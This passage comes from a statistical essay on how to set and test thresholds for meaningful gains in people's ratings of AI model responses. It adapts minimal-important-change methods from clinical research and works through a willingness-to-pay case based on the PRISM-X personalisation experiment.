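The predictive threshold is biased when the two groups are unequal. It comes out too high if more than half the people report an improvement and too low if fewer than half do, as *Clinically meaningful changes in functional independence among older patients with subacute stroke* explains. Terluin, Eekhout and Terwee (2017), in *The anchor-based minimal important change, based on receiver operating characteristic analysis*, worked out a correction from a large set of simulations:

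corrected threshold = threshold − (0.090 + 0.103 × r) × SD × ln(p / (1 − p))

In this formula, r is the correlation between rating differences and answers (0.47 for the 50 people), and SD is the standard deviation of all their rating differences (8.2 points). The correction subtracts about half a point, leaving 7.5. If the groups had been the same size, the logarithm would have been zero, and so would the correction.

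These thresholds are lower than the mean-change figure of 11.8 partly because the mean-change method measures a typical slight improvement, whereas a minimum meaningful difference should be the smallest one. In *Assessing baseline dependency of anchor-based minimal important change (MIC)*, Terluin, Roos and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 patients who each had a personal limit for calling a change "a little better", on average 7.5 points, and a higher one for "much better", on average 12.5. The ROC and predictive methods both recovered the 7.5, but the mean-change method gave 9.9 because it averages the changes of people who fall between the two limits.

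### Which of these thresholds carries over to another model

A team normally wants to calculate the threshold once and use it to judge later models. That works only if the threshold depends on how people translate rating differences into answers, not on how good the first new model was.

Suppose the new model had been better, and twice as many people had rating differences of 15 and 20. If the same share of people at each difference still answered "slightly better", most of the thresholds would rise even though people's standards had not changed.

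| Method | Original 50 people | Twice as many large differences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Mean difference | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| ROC cut-off | 10 | 10 and 15 tie |
| Predictive model | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Predictive model, corrected | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 50% point | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The last row is the rating difference at which half of the people answer "slightly better". It stays at 5 because adding more people with large differences doesn't change the share who give that answer at each difference. Vach and Saxer found the same pattern in simulations. When they raised the average change from 0 to 6 points with a standard deviation of 2, the ROC and predictive thresholds rose from below 1 to above 5, while the 50% point stayed at about 2.5. The mean difference varied little with the average change but did vary with the standard deviation.

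A company that used the predictive method to calculate its threshold from a major upgrade would then hold its next small update to too high a standard. This is a good reason to prefer the 50% point, or at least to report it. Vach and Saxer call stability a minimum requirement, because a rule that always set the threshold at 10 would also be stable. Teams can also choose a level other than 50%. A team that wanted two thirds of people to notice the improvement would set its threshold at 10 points instead of 5.

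The end of the slider is a problem for all these methods, because someone who gives the old response 95 cannot rate the new one more than 5 points higher, however much better it is. In *Establishing thresholds for meaningful within-individual change using longitudinal item response theory*, Bjorner, Terluin and colleagues (2023) criticise the mean-change, ROC and predictive methods for ignoring such limits at the ends of a scale. Their alternative uses the answers to the separate questions in a questionnaire, so it is of little help with a single slider.

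Calculating separate thresholds for people who rated the old response low and those who rated it high can also produce a difference that isn't real. A team might do this to check whether the threshold varies along the scale, as it seemed to among the arthritis patients. In the 2021 simulation, Terluin and colleagues split simulated patients by starting score, with the true threshold set at 7.5 whatever that score was. The predictive method gave 8.9 for the half that started low and 6.3 for the half that started high.

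Noise in the ratings explains this. Some people are in the low half only because they happened to rate the old response too low, and the same error makes their difference look too large. Terluin and colleagues recommend splitting people by a second, independent measurement. For AI responses, the team could use other people's ratings of the old response.

### Why the direction of a regression matters

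When the anchor is an amount, such as money or minutes, researchers often relate it to the ratings with a regression line. The line that predicts ratings from the anchor can give a very different threshold from the line that predicts the anchor from ratings.

In another invented example, people rate two models and say how much more they would pay per week for one than for the other. The differences in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the differences in payment have a standard deviation of $2. Both average zero, and their correlation is 0.4. The cut-point is 25 cents a week.

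The slope of a regression line is the correlation times the standard deviation of the predicted variable, divided by the standard deviation of the predictor. Predicting ratings from payments gives a slope of 0.4 × 20/2 = 4 points per dollar, so 25 cents corresponds to 1.0 point. Predicting payments from ratings gives a slope of 0.4 × 2/20 = $0.04 per point, so 25 cents corresponds to 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 points.

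With c for the cut-point, r for the correlation, and s_R and s_P for the standard deviations of the rating and payment differences, the two thresholds are

ratings from payments: c × r × s_R / s_P

payments from ratings: c × s_R / (r × s_P)

Dividing the first threshold by the second cancels everything except r, leaving r². Here r² is 0.16, and 1.0 is 16% of 6.25. The two thresholds agree only if the correlation is perfect.

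A third option is to match standard deviations, without using the correlation. Twenty-five cents is one eighth of a standard deviation of payments, and one eighth of a standard deviation of ratings is 2.5 points, so the threshold is 2.5 points. Fayers and Hays (2013) recommend this method in *Don't middle your MIDs* and advise against regression.

| Correlation | Ratings predicted from payments | Standard deviations matched | Payments predicted from ratings |
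|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.4 | 1.0 point | 2.5 points | 6.25 points |
| 0.1 | 0.25 points | 2.5 points | 25 points |

Fayers and Hays object to the first column because a weaker anchor gives a lower threshold, so researchers could make the threshold almost as small as they liked by choosing a poor anchor. In their example, a study of eye patients used a gain of 15 letters on a sight test as the anchor for a questionnaire about vision, although the two measures had a correlation below 0.3. The study used regression and reported a threshold of 4.34 points, while matching standard deviations gives 21.8. The study also grouped together everyone who gained 15 letters or more, which pushes the threshold up, so the effect of the regression is hard to isolate.

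The last column has the opposite problem, because a weaker correlation raises the threshold. With a correlation of 0.3, predicting letters from questionnaire scores would put the threshold for the eye patients at about 73 points, more than their average score of 69.3. A company that wants its gain to look important therefore has a reason to predict ratings from a weak anchor, while a competitor has a reason to predict the anchor from ratings.

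Matching standard deviations avoids both problems, but it ignores whether the anchor and the questionnaire are correlated. It would give the same 2.5 points if people had written down payments at random, as long as the standard deviation was still $2. Fayers and Hays therefore want a correlation of at least 0.371 before anyone uses the method. They also concede that if half a standard deviation on the anchor counts as important, the method always returns half a standard deviation on the questionnaire, whichever anchor is used.

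The three figures mean different things. People who would pay 25 cents more for a model rate it 1.0 point higher on average. A payment difference of 25 cents is as large as a rating difference of 2.5 points, relative to how much each kind of difference varies between people. And people who rate a model 6.25 points higher would pay 25 cents more for it on average. Someone who has measured a gain in ratings and wants to know what it is worth needs the third figure, which comes from predicting payments from ratings. Yet health researchers who use regression often do the opposite. Mouelhi and colleagues describe the usual procedure as predicting the score from the anchor and using the coefficient as the threshold.

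### One person's rating and the average of many

A threshold for one person helps decide whether that person's two ratings differ meaningfully, and a threshold for a group average helps decide whether a new model's average gain is worth having. One can be several times the other. Most reward-model gains are averages, so the group threshold is usually the relevant one.

Health researchers disagree about whether the thresholds they calculate apply to individuals or to differences between groups. *Three ways to quantify uncertainty in individually applied "minimally important change" values* (2010) describes thresholds as derived from groups but always applied to individuals. Hays and Peipert (2021), in *Between-group minimally important change versus individual treatment responders*, present them as a way to judge differences between groups. Fayers and Hays point out that if someone uses a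 group's mean change to classify its members, about half of the people who improved slightly will fall below it. In the dataset of 50, the mean-change threshold was 11.8, and 14 of the 30 people who called the new response "slightly better" fell below it because they had rated the response no more than 10 points higher.

Noise affects the difference between one person's ratings much more than the average difference across a group. Suppose, in the payment example, that each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The error in the difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √2 × 10 = 14.1 points. Health researchers multiply this by 1.96 to get the minimal detectable change, the smallest difference they can distinguish from noise in one person with 95% confidence, which here is 28 points. For the average of 1,000 people, whose differences have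 a standard deviation of 20, the corresponding margin is 1.96 × 20/√1,000, or 1.2 points. A 6-point difference could therefore matter to one person but be too small to detect from their two ratings, even though it would be easy to detect in the average.

Noise also changes the calculated threshold. In the example, it accounts for half of the variance in rating differences, 200 out of 400. The slope for predicting payments is the covariance of payments and rating differences divided by the variance of rating differences, or (0.4 × 20 × 2)/400 = $0.04 per point. Without the noise, the covariance would be the same but the variance would be 200, so the slope would be $0.08 and the threshold 3.1 points instead of 6.25. For one person, 6.25 is the right figure, because part of any large difference is probably noise. The noise cancels out in the average of a large group, so a gain of about 3.1 points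 there should be worth 25 cents a week. This assumes that a gain from a better model goes with the same extra payment as an equal difference between two people's ratings.

Random errors in the ratings don't bias the threshold from the other regression, which predicts ratings from payments, but errors in the payments make it too low. A team could estimate the noise in the ratings by asking some people to rate the same pair of responses twice.

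When ratings are noisy, the 50% point is less stable than Vach and Saxer's result might suggest, because the relation between recorded differences and people's answers changes with how much better the new model is on average. Suppose people call a response "slightly better" when the true difference they experience exceeds 5 points, and half the variance in recorded differences is noise. If the two models are equally good on average, a recorded difference of 10 corresponds to a true difference of about 5, so the 50% point will be 10. If the new model is truly 8 points better on average, a recorded difference of 2 corresponds to that same true difference, so the 50% point will be 2. Averaging several ratings per person before fitting the curve would reduce the problem.

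For a group, the fitted curve can be more informative than any single threshold. In the dataset of 50, 33% of people with a rating difference of 0 answered "slightly better", and the curve gives 40% for a difference of 2. If a new model raised everyone's rating difference from 0 to 2, the gain would be below every threshold calculated from those data, but about 6 more people in 100 would call its response slightly better. Vach and Saxer suggest converting gains this way, although they note that researchers still dispute whether a group difference can be treated like one person's change.

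### Learning the threshold from many experiments

All these methods compare people with one another. People who rate a model higher may also be willing to pay more because they are richer or like AI, in which case improving the ratings would bring in less money than expected. A/B tests avoid this problem by assigning versions at random. Each test estimates the effect on ratings and the effect on the anchor. After several tests, the team can plot each one as a point and fit a line that predicts the anchor effect from the rating effect.

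Medical statisticians developed this approach for surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for slower outcomes such as survival. They used to summarise the fit by R², the squared correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, found R² difficult to interpret. They proposed using the surrogate threshold effect instead, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome. For AI responses, it is the smallest rating effect whose prediction interval for the anchor effect excludes zero.

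The prediction interval covers the likely result of one new experiment. For a rating effect x, a 95% interval is the predicted anchor effect plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

where n is the number of past experiments, s is the typical distance of their results from the line, x̄ is their average rating effect, and S is the sum of squared distances from that average. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and depends on n.

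Burzykowski's *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* lists the results of ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer. The surrogate is the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies, and the true outcome is survival. A simple line through the ten results has an R² of 0.93. For this line, the formula gives a surrogate threshold effect of about 26%. A new treatment therefore has to reduce the rate of worsening or death by at least that much before one can confidently predict any survival benefit.

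Even this impressive fit depends heavily on one trial, which had only 148 patients and by far the largest effects. Without it, R² falls to 0.55 and the surrogate threshold effect rises to about 31%.

The interval soon becomes too wide to be useful as the number of experiments falls. In an invented example, each extra rating point predicts another 4 cents a week, and the results of past experiments typically lie 5 cents from the fitted line. Including the last term under the square root, which this calculation leaves out, would widen the intervals further.

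| Past experiments | Multiplier t | Margin around the prediction | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 73 cents | 18.3 points |
| 4 | 4.3 | 24 cents | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12 cents | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 2.0 | 10 cents | 2.5 points |

Two points determine a line, so with three experiments only one is left to estimate how far results stray from it. The multiplier is large because s is then very uncertain. Adding experiments beyond about ten hardly improves the threshold, which by then depends mostly on the real scatter between experiments. Only a more closely related anchor or larger experiments could reduce that scatter.

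The surrogate threshold effect is lenient in one respect, because it requires only an anchor effect above zero. With ten experiments, a gain of 3.0 points would justify predicting that people will pay extra, but perhaps only a cent. If the cut-point is 25 cents and the team wants the whole interval above it, the gain has to be (25 + 12)/4, or about 9.3 points.

Measurement error is a further problem when the effects are small, as they often are in tests of AI models. The same users usually supply both the ratings and the anchor, so if the group with the new version happens to contain more enthusiasts, both effects will be overestimated. Across many small tests, these chance differences can produce a convincing slope even if better ratings never lead to higher payments. Burzykowski shows that when estimation error dominates, the correlation between the estimated effects mostly reflects the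 correlation between their errors. His statistical adjustment for this raised R² from 0.93 to 0.98 in the colorectal trials. The adjustment becomes unreliable when the true effects vary less between experiments than the errors do, so a team needs some tests of large improvements as well as small ones.

The tests should also cover different kinds of change to the responses. Burzykowski calls applying the line to a new type of treatment a "leap of faith" and wants evidence from several classes of treatment first. Similarly, a line fitted to tests of more accurate responses may not predict what people will pay for a friendlier tone.

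## Testing whether a gain exceeds the threshold

Suppose a team has set its threshold at 3 points on a 0–100 slider, and a new model then gains 4 points on average. Another sample of raters might have given a gain of 2 or 6 points, so the team should compare the threshold with the whole 95% confidence interval around the gain. The gain exceeds the threshold if the whole interval lies above 3, and falls short if the whole interval lies below 3. If the interval contains 3, the result is inconclusive. Five invented results show how these conclusions differ from those of the usual test of whether a gain is significantly above zero.

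| Average gain | 95% interval | Significantly above zero? | Verdict for a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 to 6.2 | Yes | Exceeds |
| 4 | 1.5 to 6.5 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Falls short |
| 1 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | Falls short |
| 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 | No | Inconclusive |

The three gains significantly above zero get three different verdicts, because significance only means that the interval excludes zero. Of the two non-significant gains, one has an interval narrow enough to rule out a gain of 3 points, while the other has an interval that runs from a small loss to a worthwhile gain.

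Statisticians call a test of whether a gain exceeds the threshold a minimum-effect test. An equivalence test checks whether a difference is too small to matter in either direction, so here the interval must lie between −3 and 3. In *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) recommend running both tests together, with a 95% interval for the minimum-effect test and a 90% interval for the equivalence test. The 90% interval still keeps the risk of wrongly dismissing a difference that matters at 5%, because such a difference can lie beyond only one of the two limits. The table uses the 95% interval for both tests, which is simpler and slightly stricter.

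A result can pass both the significance test and the equivalence test. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, describes an imagined experiment in which the average moods of two groups of 200 people differ by 0.32 points. The smallest difference that matters is 0.5 points. The observed difference is significant (p = 0.003), but its 90% interval runs from 0.14 to just under 0.50, so it is also too small to matter. With 15 people in each group, the same difference would be inconclusive.

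Isager and Fitzgerald warn against concluding that a gain matters just because it is significantly above zero and has failed the equivalence test. The 4-point gain in the table meets both conditions, but the true gain could be as low as 1.5.

They also show how a company can attach a decision to each verdict. In their example, a company tests a sales tactic and treats any effect below $10,000 a month as zero. It will require the tactic if the gain is larger than that, ban it if the loss is larger than that, and let branches choose if the effect counts as zero. If the result is inconclusive, the company keeps collecting data. However, a team that checks after every batch and stops as soon as the interval clears the threshold will reach false verdicts more than 5% of the time. It should fix the number of checks in advance and use wider intervals to allow for them.

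### How many comparisons a verdict takes

The number of independent comparisons or ratings a team needs depends on the distance between the true gain and the threshold:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / (true gain − threshold)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance that the whole interval will lie above the threshold. For a win rate p, SD² is p(1 − p). If the threshold is a win rate of 52% and the true win rate is 54%, then SD² is 0.248, the distance is 0.02, and n is about 4,900 comparisons. Showing that the same model wins more than 50% of the time would take about 1,200. If the true win rate were 53%, showing that it exceeds 52% would take about 19,500.

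Showing that a model with a true win rate of 50% falls short of a 52% threshold takes about 4,900 comparisons. For slider ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, showing that a true gain of 3 points exceeds a 2-point threshold would take about 3,100 people.

A team can easily choose a sample size for the wrong test. Lee's rule gives the number of judgements needed to show that a win rate differs from 50%, which is about 6,600 for a win rate of 52%. It doesn't give the number needed to show that the win rate exceeds a threshold of 52%. If the true win rate is exactly 52%, then 95% of the intervals will contain 52% however many judgements the team collects, so the verdict will nearly always be inconclusive. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* makes the same point about psychology experiments. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or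 theoretically relevant?* (Riesthuis and Cribbie, 2025) reviewed psychology studies that used minimum-effect tests, and found that only seven of 30 sample-size calculations were for such a test.

The team therefore has to plan for a particular gain above the threshold. Lee suggests estimating the gain from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and gives the example of a 56% win rate in 50 judgements. The 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, which is too wide to help a team whose threshold is 52%. The team would do better to plan for the smallest gain above the threshold that it would regret missing.

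### Several answers from each rater

These calculations assume that every comparison is independent, but most raters make several. Someone who likes short responses will tend to choose the model that writes them each time, so their tenth answer adds less information than their first. If each rater makes m comparisons and the correlation between answers from the same rater is ρ, the team must multiply the number of comparisons by

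1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so the team would need about 7,100 comparisons rather than 4,900, and 710 raters to make them. With 100 comparisons per rater, the team would need about 29,000 comparisons from 290 raters.

Asking the same people for more answers eventually stops helping. One rater's comparisons are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, or 20 when the correlation ρ is 0.05. At that correlation, getting the equivalent of 4,900 independent comparisons takes at least about 245 raters. The limit is much lower for AI judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

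The figure of 0.05 is an assumption. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured this correlation among the annotators whose judgements train AI models. Lee checked whether answers to the same prompt were correlated on Chatbot Arena and found almost no effect, but users there rarely repeat a prompt, and Lee did not check whether answers from the same person were correlated.

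A small experiment suggests that the correlation could be higher than 0.05. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. In one set of 20 pairs, they preferred GPT-5's story to that of its predecessor, GPT-4o, in 60% of 140 judgements. If all 140 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 68%, and the preference would be significant. After allowing for differences between readers and between story pairs, the researchers reported an interval of 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%.

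One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of the 60 pairs, and another chose it in 80%. The researchers' estimates of how much readers differ imply a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 between choices by the same reader, though seven readers are too few to establish it. At a correlation of 0.15, with ten comparisons per rater, the number of comparisons needed would rise from 4,900 to about 11,500.

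### Common benchmarks are too small

Many teams compare models on a benchmark with a fixed set of requests and an AI judge. To save money, these benchmarks usually compare each model with a single reference model instead of with every other model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, calculated how many requests this design needs. (Their "anchor" is the reference model, not a measure that gives ratings a meaning.)

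A request helps to separate two models only if they get different results against the reference model. In tests of 22 reference models, between 45% and 61% of requests were informative in this way on average. The strongest model was the worst reference because it beat nearly everything.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that detecting a 55% win rate with 80% probability, using a one-sided 5% test, takes 617 informative requests. Getting that many takes between 1,012 and 1,372 requests in total, but Arena-Hard-v2.0, a widely used benchmark, has only 750. That is enough to detect a 60% win rate, which takes at most 341. Taking the strength of each preference into account would reduce the number needed to detect a 55% win rate from 1,143 to 930 with a typical reference model.

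All these figures are for showing that one model is better by any amount. By the formula above, a team would need about 2,200 informative requests to show that a 55% win rate exceeds a threshold of 52%. With a typical reference model, that means about 4,000 requests in total, more than five times the size of the benchmark. A larger benchmark would still measure an AI judge's preferences rather than people's.

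### When the threshold is uncertain too

The verdict should also allow for the threshold's confidence interval. Suppose a model gains 6 points, with an interval from 5 to 7, and the threshold is 4, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.9. The standard errors are then 0.5 for the gain and 1.5 for the threshold. If the two estimates come from different people, the standard error of their difference is √(0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.6. The gain is 2 points above the threshold, with an interval from −1.1 to 5.1, so the verdict is inconclusive, although the gain would clearly exceed the threshold if the threshold were exact.

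Even if the team knew the gain exactly, the interval would still run from −0.9 to 4.9, so it needs more anchor data.

If the same people supplied both the gain and the threshold, errors in the two estimates may be related, and the simple formula no longer works. The team can use a bootstrap instead. The team draws a random sample of its participants with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each person's ratings and anchor answers together. It then recalculates the gain and the threshold and subtracts the threshold from the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the interval lies entirely above zero, the gain exceeds the threshold.

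Bootstrapping the threshold can go wrong when it comes from a regression, because the team divides the cut-point by the slope. In some bootstrap samples the slope may be close to zero, which makes the threshold enormous, or negative, which makes it meaningless. It is safer to multiply the gain by the slope and compare the result with the cut-point. If people pay 4 cents a week more for each extra rating point, a gain of 5 points is worth 20 cents a week, and the team can bootstrap that figure.

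The team can report the verdict for a range of cut-points, so that readers can apply the one they find reasonable, because the bootstrap does not resolve disagreement about where the cut-point should be. Suppose the interval for the 5-point gain runs from 4 to 6 points and, for simplicity, the 4-cent slope is exact. The gain is then worth between 16 and 24 cents a week. It exceeds any cut-point below 16 cents and falls short of any above 24, and the result is inconclusive for cut-points in between.

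### What an average gain hides

A new model can be better on average and still give many people a worse response. Suppose people rate the new model's response an average of 3 points higher than the old model's, these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a difference of 5 points matters to an individual. Then about 46% of people rate the new response more than 5 points higher, about 34% rate it more than 5 points lower, and the other 20% rate the two responses within 5 points of each other.

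Only part of the 46% comes from the 3-point gain. If the two models were equally good on average and the spread were the same, 40% of differences would be above +5 and 40% below −5. The gain therefore adds about 6 people in 100 to the group that clearly prefers the new response and removes about 6 from the group that clearly prefers the old one.

The spread also includes rating noise, so the share of people who truly experience a difference of more than 5 points depends on how much of the variance in the recorded differences is noise:

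| Share of variance that is noise | Standard deviation of true differences | Truly above +5 | Truly below −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 46% | 34% |
| Half | 14.1 | 44% | 29% |
| 90% | 6.3 | 38% | 10% |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, everyone experiences the same 3-point improvement. The recorded ratings could look identical in all four cases. The team can tell them apart by asking people to rate the same pair again after they have forgotten their first ratings. The correlation between the first and second differences estimates the share of variance that is not noise, so a correlation of 0.5 would point to the second row.

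Agreement between different people cannot replace this check, because people may disagree for good reasons. In the short-story experiment, the reliability of a single reader's judgement was only 0.08, where 1 would mean that readers agreed perfectly on the better story in each pair. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to differences in taste. That is plausible, but each reader judged each pair only once, so the data cannot separate taste from noise.

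Even without noise, a person's preference between one pair of responses is weak evidence of which model suits them better overall, because someone who prefers the old model's recipe may prefer the new model's travel advice. The team has to collect ratings from each person on many requests to find out how many people the new model serves worse.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing results

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether 25 AI judges give the same verdict when their instructions are reworded. For each judge, they compared how often its verdicts matched across two wordings with how often they matched when the wording stayed the same. They treated a drop in agreement of less than 0.02, or two percentage points, as too small to matter. They state that they set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

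Agreement fell by 0.181 for rating the coherence of summaries, 0.057 for checking facts, 0.045 for choosing the response people had preferred, and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant passage. All four drops were significantly different from zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this was almost guaranteed, because their measure is negative on average whenever two wordings affect a judge even slightly differently.

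If the 25 judges had been independent, all four losses would also have exceeded the 0.02 threshold. But seven of the judges came from one company, and models from the same company share training data and methods. After the researchers allowed for this and for testing four tasks, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy exceeded the threshold.

Coherence would also pass at a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, but factual accuracy would not. Bellibatlu and colleagues report the result at 0.05, and their published averages and standard errors imply the one at 0.03. The verdict on factual accuracy therefore depends on the choice of 0.02, which the researchers made after some of the results were in. Nothing suggests that they chose it to get a particular answer, but without their disclosure, readers would have had no reason to treat the two verdicts differently.

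Researchers do not always report when they set their threshold. Riesthuis and Cribbie reviewed 60 thresholds and found that researchers had set 44 before the study and six afterwards, but could not tell when the other ten were set.

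## A worked case with willingness to pay

PRISM-X, an experiment from September 2025, has the data needed to try the method on AI responses. The same people rated four models and said how much they would pay for each, so a difference in ratings can be converted into money and compared with a cut-point.

### Four models, rated and priced by the same people

The 530 returning PRISM participants came from 52 countries. Kirk and colleagues hid the models' identities and gave the models new labels for each topic.

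The base model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Kirk and colleagues trained it further in two ways. Pooled fine-tuning used everyone's PRISM ratings together. In personalised fine-tuning, the model also learned a short numerical code for each person, which it received with that person's messages. The fourth model used personalised prompting, with no extra training. It received a written description of the user, with basic facts such as age and employment and, for some participants, a summary of their earlier conversations and preferences.

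Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the assistant with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The training penalty is the one used for reward models, with β × g in place of the reward score. The term g is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and its probability under the original one, and β is a constant that limits how far the new model drifts from the original. The experiment therefore measures gains from preference tuning, not from a reward model. A conversion from rating points to money should apply to both if the responses improve in similar ways, because the conversion describes the people who rate and bid.

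Participants talked to the models about four topics: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. For each topic they typed an opening message, saw four responses and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation on a 0–100 slider. They also used a slider to bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each model.

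### Why a truthful bid is the best bid

A buyer who has to pay whatever amount they name will name less than the product is worth to them. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, published in 1964, removes the incentive to underbid. The buyer bids the most they would pay, then learns a price that the bid could not influence, usually one drawn at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the buyer gets the product at that price; otherwise there is no sale.

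Suppose a subscription is worth $3 a week to someone. The table shows what that person gains or loses with three different bids.

| Price | Bid of $2 | Bid of $3 | Bid of $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | gains $2.00 | gains $2.00 | gains $2.00 |
| $2.50 | no sale | gains $0.50 | gains $0.50 |
| $4.00 | no sale | no sale | loses $1.00 |

The truthful bid of $3 is never worse than the others, because a lower bid risks missing a good deal and a higher one risks a bad deal.

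Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, measured willingness to pay with real stakes. Participants searched a catalogue of live events in New York with filters, an AI chat, or both, and chose the event they found most appealing. They then chose between a ticket and money for each amount on a list from $0 to $50. One participant in 20 received their choice from a randomly selected line of the list.

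Kirk and colleagues told participants that they would pick one of the four assistants at random and sell a subscription to it at cost to anyone whose bid was high enough. In one of the two examples participants worked through first, a man bids $8 for a model that costs $3 and pays $3. But there were no subscriptions to sell, and the researchers told participants this at the end. Participants had a reason to bid truthfully only if they believed a subscription was for sale. Kirk and colleagues describe the bids as hypothetical.

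### From rating points to cents

The next table compares each model with the base model. The estimates adjust for the topic, technical errors, and the tendency of some people to rate or bid higher than others whatever they are shown.

| Model | Rating difference (95% interval) | Difference in weekly bid (95% interval) | Cents per rating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) | +$0.43 (0.34 to 0.52) | 7.4 |
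| Pooled fine-tuning | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) | +$0.33 (0.24 to 0.42) | 7.6 |
| Personalised prompting | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) | −$0.22 (−0.31 to −0.13) | 6.1 |

A straight line can summarise the three comparisons. It should pass through zero, because a model that people rate the same as the base model should attract the same bid. With x for the rating differences and y for the bid differences, the slope of the best-fitting line is

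Σxy / Σx² = 4.71 / 65.2 = $0.072 per point.

Each rating point is therefore associated with about 7 cents a week. With a cut-point of 25 cents a week, or $13 a year, and a slope of 0.072, the threshold is 0.25/0.072 = 3.5 points. Predicting ratings from bids instead gives almost the same threshold, 3.4 points, because the three comparisons lie very close to one line. In the earlier payment example, the direction of the regression made a sixfold difference.

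The last column below compares the two fine-tuned models with each other. Their ratings differ by 1.46 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 2.78.

| Cut-point per week | Threshold | Personalised fine-tuning | Pooled fine-tuning | Personalised over pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1.4 points | Exceeds | Exceeds | Inconclusive |
| $0.25 | 3.5 points | Exceeds | Inconclusive | Falls short |
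| $0.50 | 6.9 points | Inconclusive | Falls short | Falls short |
| $1.00 | 13.8 points | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short |

If the threshold for a gain that matters is 25 cents, personalised fine-tuning is clearly worth having over the base model, but personalisation adds too little to pooled fine-tuning to matter. If the threshold is 50 cents, no gain clearly exceeds it.

These thresholds and verdicts follow by simple arithmetic from the averages Kirk and colleagues published, but they did not calculate the thresholds or verdicts themselves. The table demonstrates the method but is not a fair test of the models, because nobody set the cut-points before the results came out.

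The slope also gives a first indication of how strict medicine's half-point rule would be for AI responses. The rule's threshold of about 8 slider points is worth about 60 cents a week. Personalised fine-tuning would fall short of that threshold, although people bid 43 cents more for the personalised model than for the base model, which is about 15% of the average bid of $2.96.

Many teams report win rates instead of slider ratings. Kirk and colleagues estimate from participants' rankings that personalised fine-tuning beats the base model 59% of the time, pooled fine-tuning 58% and personalised prompting 43%. On a line through these results, 25 cents a week in willingness to pay corresponds to a win rate of roughly 56%.

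For the four models in the experiment, the thresholds add no information beyond the bids. Personalised fine-tuning exceeds 25 cents because its bid interval starts at 34 cents, while the result for pooled fine-tuning is inconclusive because its interval starts at 24 cents. Every other verdict in the table also follows from the bids alone, because the slope came from those bids. The slope becomes useful when a team has new ratings but no bids, for example if it tests next year's model with the same slider on similar people.

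### How far to trust the 7 cents

The estimate uses only three comparisons, all with the same base model. If that model happened to get unusually low ratings in this sample, all three differences would be off by the same amount. Fitting a line to all four models, without forcing it through the base model, avoids giving that model a special role and yields a slope of 7.0 cents per point. Using each comparison alone gives thresholds between 3.3 and 4.1 points for the 25-cent cut-point, and the verdicts are the same at both ends of that range.

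The uncertainty is much larger for a new model. As with A/B tests, the prediction needs a margin for how far results stray from the line. For a line through zero, the margin at a rating gain of x is

t × s × √(1 + x² / Σx²)

where the results lie typically s = 3.3 cents from the line, and t is 4.3 because there are only three of them. A new model that gains 4 points should be worth 29 cents a week, but the interval runs from 13 to 45 cents. For the whole interval to lie above 25 cents, the gain has to be about 5.9 points. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the three comparisons as independent and the new gain as exactly known.

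The experiment's technical failures provide another check on the value of a rating point. About 7% of conversations hit an error, such as a message that no processor was available. An error on a model's first response lowered its rating by 56 points and its bid by $2.57, or 4.6 cents per point. Later errors lowered the rating by 8.5 points and the bid by 44 cents, or 5.2 cents per point. At 5.2 cents per point, the 25-cent threshold would rise to 4.8 points and the result for personalised fine-tuning would become inconclusive. These figures are weak evidence against the value of 7 cents per point, because people may not judge a broken service in the same way as a mediocre response. But they suggest that the value of a rating point depends on why the rating changed.

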